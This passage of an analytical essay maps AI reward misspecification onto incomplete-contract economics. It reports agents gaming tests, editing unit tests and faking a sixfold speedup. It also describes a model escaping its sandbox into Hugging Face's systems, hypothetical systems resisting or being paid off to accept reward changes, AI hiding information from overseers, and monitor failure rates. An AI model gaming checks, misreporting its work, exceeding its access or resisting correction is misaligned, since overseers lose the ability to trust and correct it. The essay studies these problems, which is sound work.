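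However, if the buyer declines an adapted unit worth 22 under the plain option, both sides would still gain from trading it at any price between zero and 22, so both have a reason to ignore the ban on further offers. The rules of the experiments prevented such trades, but in practice two firms would have to prevent them themselves. Maskin and Tirole proposed public registration and penalties for secret deals to address this problem. The price set in the option must also exceed both the seller's cost and the value of the unadapted unit, but stay below the value of the adapted one.

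None of these games shows what AI agents would do in a long relationship, where even a purely selfish buyer may have reason to pay 15. Suppose the game with the renegotiable option repeats every period, and the seller will never deal again with a buyer that holds her up. By offering 1 instead of 15, the buyer gains 14 once but loses the 7 it would have earned from honest trade in each later period. With the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, that future trade is worth 0.9 × 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 63, so the buyer does better to pay 15. The seller's threat to leave is credible because her alternative is to sell this buyer unadapted units for almost nothing. But the threat works only if the buyer expects the seller to remember the hold-up, and it would have no reason to expect that of an AI sales agent that begins each negotiation with no record of the last one.

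## Is a badly specified AI objective an incomplete contract?

Yao and colleagues gave the AI agents in their hold-up games the objective of maximising a firm's profit, which matched what the experimenters wanted. Designers usually find it harder to say what they want. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, they write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take in each situation. Training makes the system more likely to do whatever earns a high total.

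OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players usually try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing, so they used the score as the reward. The system found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing its turns to hit three targets as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

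Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. The learning algorithm worked properly, and the fault lay in the task the researchers had set.

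Many researchers call this reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as poor performance on the true reward caused by optimising an imperfect stand-in for it. A stand-in is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. The boat's score was hackable because the system could earn more by circling than by finishing.

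Krakovna and colleagues admit that they have no objective way to separate an exploit from a welcome surprise. AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go, startled experts with a move in its match against Lee Sedol, and the move was widely admired. The flipped block also met the stated objective in an unexpected way. The two differ only in whether the designers wanted the result, and the stated objective leaves out some of what they wanted.

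### The reasons for gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons that firms write incomplete contracts. It treats misspecification as a normal and largely unavoidable result of reward design rather than an engineering mistake. Some of the parallels it draws are more convincing than others.

| Why contracts have gaps | The parallel for rewards | How well it holds |
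|---|---|---|
| People cannot think of everything | Designers cannot think of everything | Well |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money | Well |
| A court cannot verify some facts | No known technique can teach the system some goals | Partly |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward | For timing, but not for consent |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | Somebody else fills the gap later | Weakly |
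| One party hides what it knows | Designers hide data from a system, or a system protects its reward | Weakly |

The Lego block illustrates the first two. A better reward would also have required the block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to sit directly over the blue one. Designers can add such terms once they think of them, just as the pump firms can add a clause on copper. But each term takes work, and another may always be missing.

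The parallel for verification is looser. A judge lacks evidence about what happened, whereas an engineer who cannot teach a goal lacks a technique and may later find one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case that seems closer to the court's problem. People watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. Like the judge with two reports on a whining pump, the evaluators could not establish what had happened from the evidence they had.

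Designers of AI systems face a question of timing similar to that of firms planning to revise a contract. Two firms may leave a term open because they will know more in a year, and a designer may choose between releasing a system with a rough reward and waiting to learn more. But both firms have to agree to the new term, while a designer can usually change the reward without asking anyone.

The parallel with courts has little support so far. An AI-controlled boat circling in a lagoon, for example, has no arbitrator to consult about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include third parties filling gaps in contracts among their parallels, but they leave open whether robots will need their own legal institutions.

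They also concede that strategic reasons for leaving gaps in a contract apply less obviously to AI, because designers and machines do not bargain over the reward as firms bargain over terms. They point to a training method that hides from a system whether its data come from a simulation or the real world, so that it learns what the two have in common. This gap is deliberate, but it does not help one party gain at another's expense, which is what economists mean by strategic behaviour. They also suggest that a future robot might predict a change to its reward and withhold information to prevent the change.

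*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2025) extends the comparison to language models. It defines the contract as an action paired with a reward, and treats the model as implicitly accepting or rejecting it. Rejection means that the model does not learn to produce the desired output. This stretches the idea too far, because a model that fails to learn has not refused anything, whereas a supplier that turns down a contract keeps its machines and sells to somebody else.

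*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as "mostly a conceptual framework", which is fair. Their framework explains why designers should expect gaps in an objective, but it does not predict how large the gaps will be or how a system will behave because of them.

### The vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their main example from a 2016 paper on AI safety by Dario Amodei and co-authors. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When people put it to work, a vase of water stands on its learned route. It is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over.

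Now suppose the employer hires a person on the same terms. The contract pays her for each box and does not mention vases, because there were none in the room when she signed. She walks around the vase anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that courts and custom add implied terms to her written contract, including one that she should not break things. If she does, her employer may charge her for the damage or dismiss her, other people may criticise her, and she may feel ashamed.

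These penalties can work even on an opportunist. A worker who would save $5 worth of time by walking straight into a vase will still go around it if she expects to pay $200 for breaking it. Implied terms also protect the worker, since nobody will expect her to finish the job if her employer locks her out of the room.

A rule against breaking vases would not give the robot the same ability, because the right action depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people needed urgently, nobody would care about the vase. But those people might hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would anger their gods and slow their recovery. In such cases, the worker predicts what the people around her would condemn, and when she cannot tell, she or her employer can consult a lawyer or go to court.

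Implied terms give a human worker both information about what matters and a reason to act on it, and the box-carrying robot has neither. A modern language model may have absorbed much of the information from its training text, so the reason to act on it may be harder to supply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that fines or dismissal would transfer easily to machines, and they look instead for a way to build the penalty into the system's own evaluation of its actions.

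### Does opportunism need intent?

The boat-racing system made OpenAI no promises, hid nothing and pursued only the reward OpenAI had given it. That makes it obedient on Williamson's scale of self-interest, a term he once applied to robots. Yet it followed the letter of its objective while violating the spirit, which he counted as opportunism. The system does not fit his scale, because an obedient official in his account adopts the planners' actual goals.

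Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see the same difficulty. Human agents have their own interests, so an employer has to give them a reason to put the employer's interests first. A designer chooses an AI system's goal, so in principle the designer and the system share it. But the system pursues the goal as specified in the reward function, which creates a conflict wherever the reward function differs from what people want.

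They call a system "weakly strategic" if it does well on its stated reward even when this reduces what people value. A "strongly strategic" system could rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. "Weakly strategic" suggests more planning than the boat showed, since its behaviour did not depend on predicting what OpenAI would do. Nobody had built a strongly strategic system by 2018.

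Some recent incidents fall between the two. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2026 cybersecurity test in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper classes this as reward hacking because the task rewarded finding solutions, with no stated requirement to find them inside the test environment. This was much more extreme than a boat going in circles, but the model did not have to change its objective or resist a change to it.

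They also describe Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs. The review found three runs in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems through a badly configured test environment. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, and the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Their behaviour looks at least as much like the mistake of Hodgson's employee, who misunderstood "post it", as like opportunism.

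Williamson's case for governance requires only that one party might exploit gaps in the contract. The car maker needs protection from a parts maker that might do this, whatever the parts maker is thinking. Benjamin Klein made a similar point about hold-up.

Guile affects how much checking is needed for protection. OpenAI's researchers could spot the boat's error just by watching it go in circles. The hovering robot hand looked successful, so catching its error would have required a second camera or some other independent check. Nothing suggests that the system meant to deceive anyone, but its evaluators needed to give its work the same kind of inspection they would give a dishonest supplier's accounts.

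The more important difference is that designers can try to change an agent's goals. A car maker must take its supplier's self-interest as given, whereas OpenAI could retrain the boat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not discuss Williamson's general clause, but a designer's version of it would be an instruction to do whatever the designers would want. If training could make a system follow that instruction sincerely, the system would belong in the part of Williamson's table where foresight is limited but nobody is opportunistic. However, the designers could judge whether the training had worked only from the behaviour they checked.

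### Qualities that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, present a model of what happens when designers check only part of what they care about. It adapts Holmström and Milgrom's analysis of the teacher who neglects whatever the tests do not measure. Their main result rests on four axioms:

- The quality of a piece of work has several dimensions.
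- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than matter.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.

Wang and Huang also assume that the score partly drives the agent's behaviour, to a degree measured by a number *λ* between 0 and 1, which they call the alignment gap. If the designers give a quality the weight *w* and the evaluation gives it the weight *r*, the agent acts as if its weight were *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*. A quality that the evaluation leaves out gets only (1 − *λ*)*w*. They claim only that the formula describes what the agent does, not that the agent calculates any of this.

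Suppose a coding agent has ten hours of computing time to divide between making a program fast and making it readable, and the tests score only speed. To the designers, each quality is worth 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it. The best division is five hours each, for a total value of 44.7. If λ is 0.5 and *r* and *w* are both 1, speed has an effective weight of 1 and readability a weight of 0.5. The agent then spends eight hours on speed and two on readability, and the total falls to 42.4. With λ at 0.8, it spends less than half an hour on readability, and the total is 37.2.

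Wang and Huang prove that, within their model, the agent never puts more effort into an unscored quality than the designers would want and normally puts in less, so the work is worth less than it could have been. They add that AI designers have an advantage over employers because they can often compute how strongly an automated evaluator responds to each quality. Designers could therefore rank the qualities most at risk before releasing a system.

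Their second result concerns agents that use tools such as search engines and databases. It adds a fifth axiom, that each pair of tools can create a quality of its own, because an agent can use two tools correctly but pass the wrong information from one to the other. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities, one for each tool and one for each pair, and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A team that can check five qualities per tool covers up to 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. As tools are added, the share covered falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

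Wang and Huang say that these axioms make reward hacking inevitable, but their model does not fully support the claim. It assumes that λ is above zero, but an agent with no alignment gap would divide its time perfectly even if the tests left out some qualities. It also assumes that the evaluation ignores some qualities completely. Wang and Huang argue that a single overall score does not avoid the problem because it gives the agent only one number. But if that number weighted speed and readability as the designers do, an agent that maximised it would spend five hours on each. The distortion comes from the difficulty of judging some qualities, and although it is plausible to assume this difficulty, it does not follow from the number of qualities.

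Counting also says little about importance. If most of the 4,550 unchecked qualities hardly matter, the loss from neglecting them may be small.

Wang and Huang report no experiments. Their model covers one period, so it has no reputation or learning. The agent in the model cannot interfere with the evaluation, though Wang and Huang conjecture, without proof, that an agent above some level of capability would start to make its work harder to evaluate. The parties also never have to adapt to later events. The model therefore supports the part of the analogy that comes from agency theory better than the part that comes from Williamson.

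### Faster search

Krentsel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap in software. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The model gap is the difference between the real world and the conditions under which they test a program.

In one of their cases, an AI agent had to speed up a program that stores and returns users' values. The agent reported a roughly sixfold speedup, and the program passed every test. But the test values followed a predictable pattern, so the agent had made the program save only the number that generated them and recalculate each value on request. Nobody had thought it necessary to state in the requirements that the program must keep whatever values users supply, and the tests did not resemble real use.

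Krentsel and colleagues cite incomplete-contract theory to support their claim that nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. They allow exceptions for narrow tasks. Engineers can state exactly what a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers should output and prove that it produces that output, though the proof would not cover the circuit's power use or temperature.

People have always written incomplete requirements. Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents make the gaps more dangerous because they produce and test solutions orders of magnitude faster than people do. The requirements and tests stay fixed while the agent works, and the agent learns more about what the tests reward from every error message or score. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 hits a loophole that raises the score. An engineer who tries 20 designs has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding it, while an agent that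 tries 50,000 has a chance of more than 99 per cent.

The engineer would probably also reject the loophole if she found it, because she knows what a storage program is for. AI agents have broad knowledge from their training, but Krentsel and colleagues think nobody can rely on them to apply it when the requirements don't cover a case.

This suggests a case that Williamson's table leaves out, because the table gives both parties the same degree of rationality, either limited or unlimited. A parts maker with limited attention will overlook many of the gaps in its contract, which protects the car maker without any effort on its part. A designer with limited foresight loses that protection when facing a much more thorough searcher. Krakovna and colleagues likewise warn that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one would miss, and that accurate objectives therefore matter more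 as algorithms improve.

The argument is plausible, but Krentsel and colleagues support it with selected cases. They do not measure how often agents exploit gaps, or compare agents with people who have the same incentives and as many attempts. Some of their cases do not show exploitation. For example, one audit of a well-known coding test found that 7.8 per cent of the solutions marked correct failed the original developers' tests. Krentsel and colleagues class these as marking errors and do not claim that reward hacking was established.

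### What would count as hold-up?

A gap in an objective leads to hold-up only if someone can use it to force better terms. Suppose a hospital spends two years fitting its records and staff training to one AI scheduling system. The hospital then finds that the system fills beds efficiently but neglects patients who need follow-up visits, and wants to change the objective. Whether this is hold-up depends on who, if anyone, can refuse the change.

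Present AI systems probably cannot resist a change to their objective. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026), a philosophical paper, limits its argument to current and foreseeable systems, which it describes as unable to resist intervention by their providers. The company that runs the scheduling system can therefore change the objective without offering the system anything in return.

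However, that company could refuse the hospital or charge heavily for the change, which would be ordinary hold-up between two organisations. *Going Headless?* (2026) warns of a similar danger to firms that tailor their products to one orchestrator, a platform that chooses which outside tools an AI agent will use. Once a firm has made that investment, the platform can change how it ranks tools or add its own competing product.

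The hospital may also find the change too disruptive even if nobody objects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it but have no workable way to operate while the system is off. If a shutdown would cost the hospital $3 million, it may keep the wrong objective for years. This is the kind of failure to adapt that Williamson thought governance should prevent, but it is not hold-up, because nobody collects the $3 million or demands anything.

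Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider an AI system that can refuse a change to its reward. They suggest that designers may have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system before it will give up its original reward for a better-specified one. Similarly, when two firms discover that their contract calls for the wrong action, one usually has to pay the other to accept new terms, and the old contract determines how much.

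Suppose, as an invented example, that a system's future is worth 100 by its original reward if it keeps that reward and 20 if the designers replace it. If the system cannot resist, the designers need not offer it anything to accept the change. If resistance would succeed half the time, resisting is worth 60 on average, so the designers would have to offer 40. If resistance would always succeed, they would have to offer 80. The system therefore gains by becoming harder to change, which is one of the incentives that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect. They also advise designers to plan for the buy-out when writing the first reward. If the designers had capped that reward so that keeping it was worth only 50, a system whose resistance would succeed half the time would accept 15.

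It is unclear what the designers could offer the system in return for changing its reward. It would have to be something the original reward counts, such as more targets for the boat. Once the reward is replaced, the system no longer values what it was offered and has no reason to insist on it, so a system that foresaw this would want it before the change.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call their ideas about strongly strategic systems speculative, because nobody knew whether or how such systems would develop. They add that earlier researchers were not optimistic about building powerful systems that would neither resist nor manipulate changes to their rewards. Such a system might accept correction more readily if it were uncertain what its reward should be.

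*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models people and AI systems as two parties that bargain over resources. It requires AI systems only to act as if they had goals, whatever their inner states. If those goals give no weight to human welfare, and people cannot penalise the AI, trade can benefit both sides only while the AI needs what people supply. Suppose people need 30 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that this is enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI uses. An AI that would be half as productive without people does better to give up the 30 per cent, because it produces more with 70 per cent of the resources at full productivity than with all of them at half. An AI that would be 80 per cent as productive without people does better to keep everything.

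Mohseni stresses that a peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met. This can also happen to the owner of the printing press, but his weakness comes from money he has already spent, while people in Mohseni's model are weak because of what they could lose if bargaining failed. The model is therefore about unequal bargaining power more than hold-up in Williamson's sense. Mohseni also assumes, rather than shows, that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable.

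## What would governance mean for overseeing AI systems?

An engineer who finds a gap in an AI system's instructions will usually try to improve them first, much as a lawyer would add a clause to a contract. This takes little effort, and two groups of researchers have measured how well it works by making the instructions more explicit while keeping the task the same.

### Forbidding the exploit

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on an example and compare the output with the expected answer. Zhong and colleagues altered these tests to contradict the written task. If a function should return 4, for instance, one test might require 4 and another 5 for the same input. The share of tasks a model passed therefore measures how often it exploited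 the tests.

Every version of the instructions told the models not to modify the tests. The loosest version also told them to pass all the tests. The strictest said that if they found a faulty test, they should stop, explain the fault and not adapt their code to pass it. In another experiment, the researchers let the models end a task by flagging it for a human.

| Change | Task | Model | Exploits before | Exploits after |
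|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict wording replaces loose wording | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict wording replaces loose wording | Short problems | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict wording replaces loose wording | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict wording replaces loose wording | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag for a human | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
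| Option to flag for a human | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

On short problems, strict wording almost eliminated GPT-5's exploits and more than halved o3's. The order to pass all the tests does not explain the high exploit rates under loose wording, because both models' rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed only that order. Strict wording also had little downside, since it made no statistically significant difference to how well the models solved ordinary problems. But on software projects with many files, strict wording removed less than a fifth of GPT-5's exploits and less than a tenth of Claude Opus 4.1's.

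On the large projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed mostly by modifying the tests, which the instructions forbade. In a contract this would be a plain breach, and adding a second clause would not help much if the other side ignores the first. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods. Some followed the wording of the instruction but defeated its purpose, leaving the tests alone but changing how the program compared two values so that a wrong answer counted as right.

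Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models on tasks beyond programming in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one of their eight settings, an AI sales agent reaches the last day of the quarter and can meet its quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as one a colleague made. In another, a customer service agent can improve its ratings by withholding the feedback link from angry customers. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

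They then told the models not to use the exploit that each setting offered. The rate of gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the two settings with faulty programming tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect a smaller effect in practice, because designers of real systems would not know every possible exploit and could not write such precise instructions. The sales instruction resembles the copper clause in the pump contract, which works because both firms can name the event in advance.

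Training may have the opposite effect. The same researchers compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. The later model in each pair gamed its specification 32% to 170% more often. Both studies tested models that their makers have since replaced, so the rates may be out of date.

Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, uses Williamson's theory to argue instead that detailed specifications are themselves the right form of governance for AI-written code. A language model can produce different code each time it receives the same request, so one version may handle well something the request left out, and the next may not. Farrag therefore favours tools that turn a description of the desired behaviour into tests the program has to pass. This is good advice when the tests capture what people want, but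 extra tests do little against a model that edits them. The evidence is also thin. It consists of a literature review with no independent checks on how sources were selected, and a four-month pilot in three teams, which Farrag calls illustrative.

An added term can also do harm, as the teacher's bonus for test scores did. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply that analysis to a self-driving car. Designers can easily reward a quick journey but cannot reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. They may therefore need to weaken the reward for speed so that it does not overwhelm the reward for courtesy.

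### A way to stop

The option to flag a task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the large projects from 54% to 9%. This option is a term about who decides, and it works without anyone predicting which test will be wrong. The researchers added it to the strict wording, so the result shows how much escalation adds to clear terms, not that it can replace them.

The strict wording had already required the models to stop when they found a faulty test. But without the option, a model that stopped would only receive another report of the failed test and another turn. The pump contract would have the same defect if it required the parts maker to raise objections but named nobody to hear them. On average, letting the models resubmit raised their success on solvable projects from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their exploits on impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

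The option to escalate did not help every model, and it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered a similar way out in their three impossible settings, OpenAI's and xAI's models gamed the specification far less, while the others gamed it as much as before or slightly more. The results also varied by setting. When one file in a data-entry job was empty, permission to skip that task cut the rate of invented answers to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model.

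Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful exploits almost to zero but also made the models worse at honest work. Read-only access restored their honest performance and was especially effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing the tests. A car maker gets similar protection by keeping the noise meter in its own laboratory, where the parts maker cannot adjust it. Read-only access did not stop models from writing code that recognised a particular test.

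### Who decides what the instructions leave out

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) propose a general version of this idea in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*. They take the concept of residual control rights from Grossman and Hart and suggest dividing those rights between people and AI agents according to what each does well.

| Decisions for the AI agent | Decisions for a person |
|---|---|
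| Local choices with no time to ask, such as swerving to avoid a crash | Long-term strategy |
| Work that needs heavy computation | New tasks that call for a value judgement |
| Routine choices with a clear measure of success and limited risk | Choices with serious or irreversible safety risks |
| Choices that depend on information only the agent has | Cases that the agent is unsure about and passes on |

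In the hospital from the previous section, the scheduling system might fill beds and move routine appointments by itself, but a nurse would decide whether to cancel an operation.

Only part of the theory applies to AI systems. Grossman and Hart's owners gain from control because it protects their investments, but a scheduling system has no money of its own at stake. Miehling and colleagues do not draw this contrast, but they borrow the idea that somebody must have authority over gaps in a contract without the account of how that authority changes incentives.

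Suppose a nurse's review costs the hospital $20 and a wrong decision costs it $2,000. The system should then escalate a decision to the nurse whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1%. This rule depends on the system's own estimate of that chance, and Miehling and colleagues cite research in which language models were systematically overconfident. If the system estimates the chance at 0.5% when it is really 3%, it will skip the review, which saves the hospital $20 but loses it $60 on average from mistakes.

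Small decisions can also add up. Postponing a follow-up visit by a week is a minor risk, but if the system does this ten times, the patient goes without care for more than two months, even though no single decision was serious enough for review. Miehling and colleagues raise this problem as an open question. They see a similar problem when agents give tasks to other agents, because the original instruction constrains each new task less than the one before. People cannot watch every step as fast as agents act, and an AI monitor would need monitoring too.

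Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to ask for help could reveal something about its goals. They adapt Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which able applicants get more education because it is less of a burden for them. An AI system should likewise lose less from human intervention if its goals are close to what people want, because a person would seldom change its choice. The number of requests would be a poor signal, since a system with bad goals could ask often about matters where it had little to lose. Designers would have to look at what it asked about. The idea is speculative and concerns systems more strategic than those that existed in 2018.

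### Authority without information

A nurse may be unable to overrule the scheduling system even if she has the right to. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's preferred choice carried out. Suppose the nurse has one minute to approve each of 300 changes to the schedule, and the system has chosen both the changes and the reasons she sees. The system then makes most of the decisions, even though she holds the formal authority.

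*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to companies that use AI for advice. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even when managers keep the right to sign off. Software development offers some evidence that reviewers become overloaded. Farrag cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which accepted code changes rose by 98%, time spent on review rose by 91%, and the organisations delivered no better results. Farrag also cites research on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it.

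Aghion and Tirole found that giving an overseer better information can weaken the initiative of the people he oversees. Suppose an employee would gain 10 from carrying out her own project and must spend 6 on research to find a good one. If her manager knows enough to judge projects and replaces hers half the time, she expects to gain only 5, so she does no research. If he knows too little to interfere, she does the research. A manager may therefore get more from his staff by staying uninformed, because his ignorance makes his promise not to interfere credible.

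The employee's reluctance may matter less for AI, because designers can train a system to do the research whatever happens to its proposals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also conclude that a strategic system's behaviour may depend on what it believes people know. If people can switch it off only when they understand what it is doing, it has a reason to keep that information from them. Giving people a right to intervene could then leave them with less of the information they need to use that right.

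### Norms and written principles

An overseer has fewer gaps to settle if the system can fill some sensibly itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need help from norms and institutions outside the system's reward. They take as their model the implied term that leads a human worker to walk around the vase. They want a system that can work out what the people around it would accept in any setting. They don't propose programming a community's norms into the system, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

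Stanczak and colleagues call this ability normative competence. A language model without it might suggest an evening at a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol. Norms also change, so a model trained mostly on text from before the Covid pandemic might treat remote work as unprofessional. Stanczak and colleagues deliberately leave the technical methods to later research, so their proposal is closer to a research programme than to a safeguard that a hospital could install.

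AI developers already use written principles. In a method called constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a short list of principles, and the developer trains it on the results. The nearest counterpart in contract economics is the set of guiding principles that Frydlinger and Hart recommend to firms. One important difference is that firms discuss and agree on their principles, while a developer can write them alone. Stanczak and colleagues report that developers have drawn on legal experts, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, public consultation and sometimes their own instincts.

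AI agents like those in the hold-up experiment might ignore principles that merely appeared in their instructions. Constitutional training instead tries to change how the model tends to behave, which would be stronger protection than a signature if it worked reliably. The principles still leave gaps. Stanczak and colleagues point out that a rule against "harmful bias" doesn't define "harmful" or "bias".

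Whoever writes the principles gains control over later decisions. Park describes three levels of control. The vendor trains the model, an organisation sets its prompts and workflow, and users ask it questions. The organisation and its users can adjust their own levels but cannot undo the vendor's training.

Alignment training fits a model to values its vendor chose. Park tested how tightly this training constrains a model's recommendations, using 20 business scenarios that each had two defensible options. In one test, Meta's Llama model was much less able after the training than before it to change its recommendation when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least as rigid, but this evidence is indirect because Park could not compare them with versions without alignment training. When Park asked the models to rank the interests of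 different groups, the training had changed the order of priority without making it neutral.

The mathematics shows why a strong default is hard to reverse. If a model recommends an option with probability *p* in a neutral context, the smallest shift that would make it indifferent between the two options is

½ ln(0.5/*p*) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − *p*)).

This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0.51 when *p* is 90% and 1.61 when *p* is 99%. If a vendor's training permits shifts of up to 1, a customer could therefore reverse the 90% default but not the 99% one. Rigidity can also stop a user from talking the model into something dangerous. Park notes that a tighter limit prevents both harmful and legitimate recommendations. Choosing the limit is therefore much like choosing between a rigid and a flexible contract.

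Stanczak and colleagues warn against taking the comparison with contracts too literally. It can suggest that the designer's task is to finish the contract, and distract from the question of who should have a say in it. They want the people a system affects to help shape its objectives through repeated feedback and public deliberation. This would spread control more widely, but it would not make the resulting principles complete.

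### Reputation and liability

The prospect of future business can keep the parts maker honest, but an AI agent negotiating for it earns none of the profit from that business. The agent will protect the relationship only if it is trained or instructed to consider future business.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, see this as a problem of missing institutions. Relational contracts between people usually depend on shared norms and payments, while developers typically train AI agents to pursue narrow goals, such as increasing the number of customers served. Hadfield and Koh ask whether records, or some form of money, could serve the same purpose for AI agents as norms and payments do for people.

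A record is useful only if it stays attached to the right agent. People have legal identities and companies have to register, but Hadfield and Koh found no comparable system for AI agents when they wrote in September 2025. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite a theoretical result by Harry Pei that when participants can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived participants but can sometimes survive among those with moderate lifespans. But if records are permanent, one accidental breach might exclude an otherwise reliable agent for good.

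The law could instead make a person or company liable for everything its agent does. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and an owner who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it does. Alternatively, the law could treat the agent as a legal person with assets that a court could seize. Those assets would resemble the bond in the pump deal and would compensate a victim, but they would deter the agent only if its objective penalized losing them.

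Liability and reputation can still restrain the company that builds or uses the system, because it has money and customers to lose. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses transaction cost reasoning to predict where responsibility for the work will stay. An accounting firm might buy an AI service that extracts figures from invoices, since errors are easy to check and the supplier can accept the blame. It would keep control of the evidence, review and signature for an audit, because checking the result takes a lot of work and the firm cannot pass on its responsibility. The paper illustrates its theory with worked examples but does not test it statistically.

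Hydari and Muzaffar also describe how an organisation can lose track of its own rules. An employee might tell an agent in plain language when to escalate an insurance claim. After hundreds of such instructions, the organisation is following rules that have no owner, no history of changes and no record of tests. They call the work of finding and reconciling these rules "rule debt". An overseer may then not know which rule to correct.

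### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluation of AI systems plays the role that audit rights and expert arbitrators play in contracts between firms. It can allow customers and courts to rely on facts that only the developer could otherwise see. For example, in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

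An evaluation matters more if its result changes who has the right to decide. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose this for AI agents that act inside a user's account on a shopping site or social network. If the site can block any agent, it can hold up a company that has adapted one to work there. If users can let in any agent they like, that company may neglect risks that fall on others. They would protect access for agents that meet a checkable standard, including limits on the data they use and records that others can audit, while the site could still refuse the rest.

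Suppose a company would spend $3 million adapting an agent that creates $5 million of value. Another $500,000 of safety work would prevent $2 million of harm, but only $200,000 of that harm would fall on the company.

| Who controls access | What the company does | Total net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The site, which would demand half the value | Does not build the agent, because it would get back only $2.5 million | $0 |
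| The user, with the company keeping $4 million of the value | Builds the agent but skips the safety work | $0 |
| The user, but only for certified agents | Builds the agent and does the safety work | $1.5 million |

The figures are invented to show the mechanism, and Zhang and Xu also describe their simulations as illustrative. Their model is about access to accounts, but a similar rule could cover the release of a new AI model. The developer would decide alone if the AI model met an agreed standard, and would otherwise need an outside body's consent. Hadfield and Koh discuss a related idea, licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance, and leave open whether public or private bodies should issue them.

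Any such rule depends on how well the evaluator can judge. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of exploits on short problems but only 42–65% on large projects. Two monitors that each catch 60% of exploits would together miss 16% if their mistakes were independent, but 40% if they were copies of one model and missed the same cases. Hadfield and Koh raise the general concern that the errors of copied AI agents may not cancel out.

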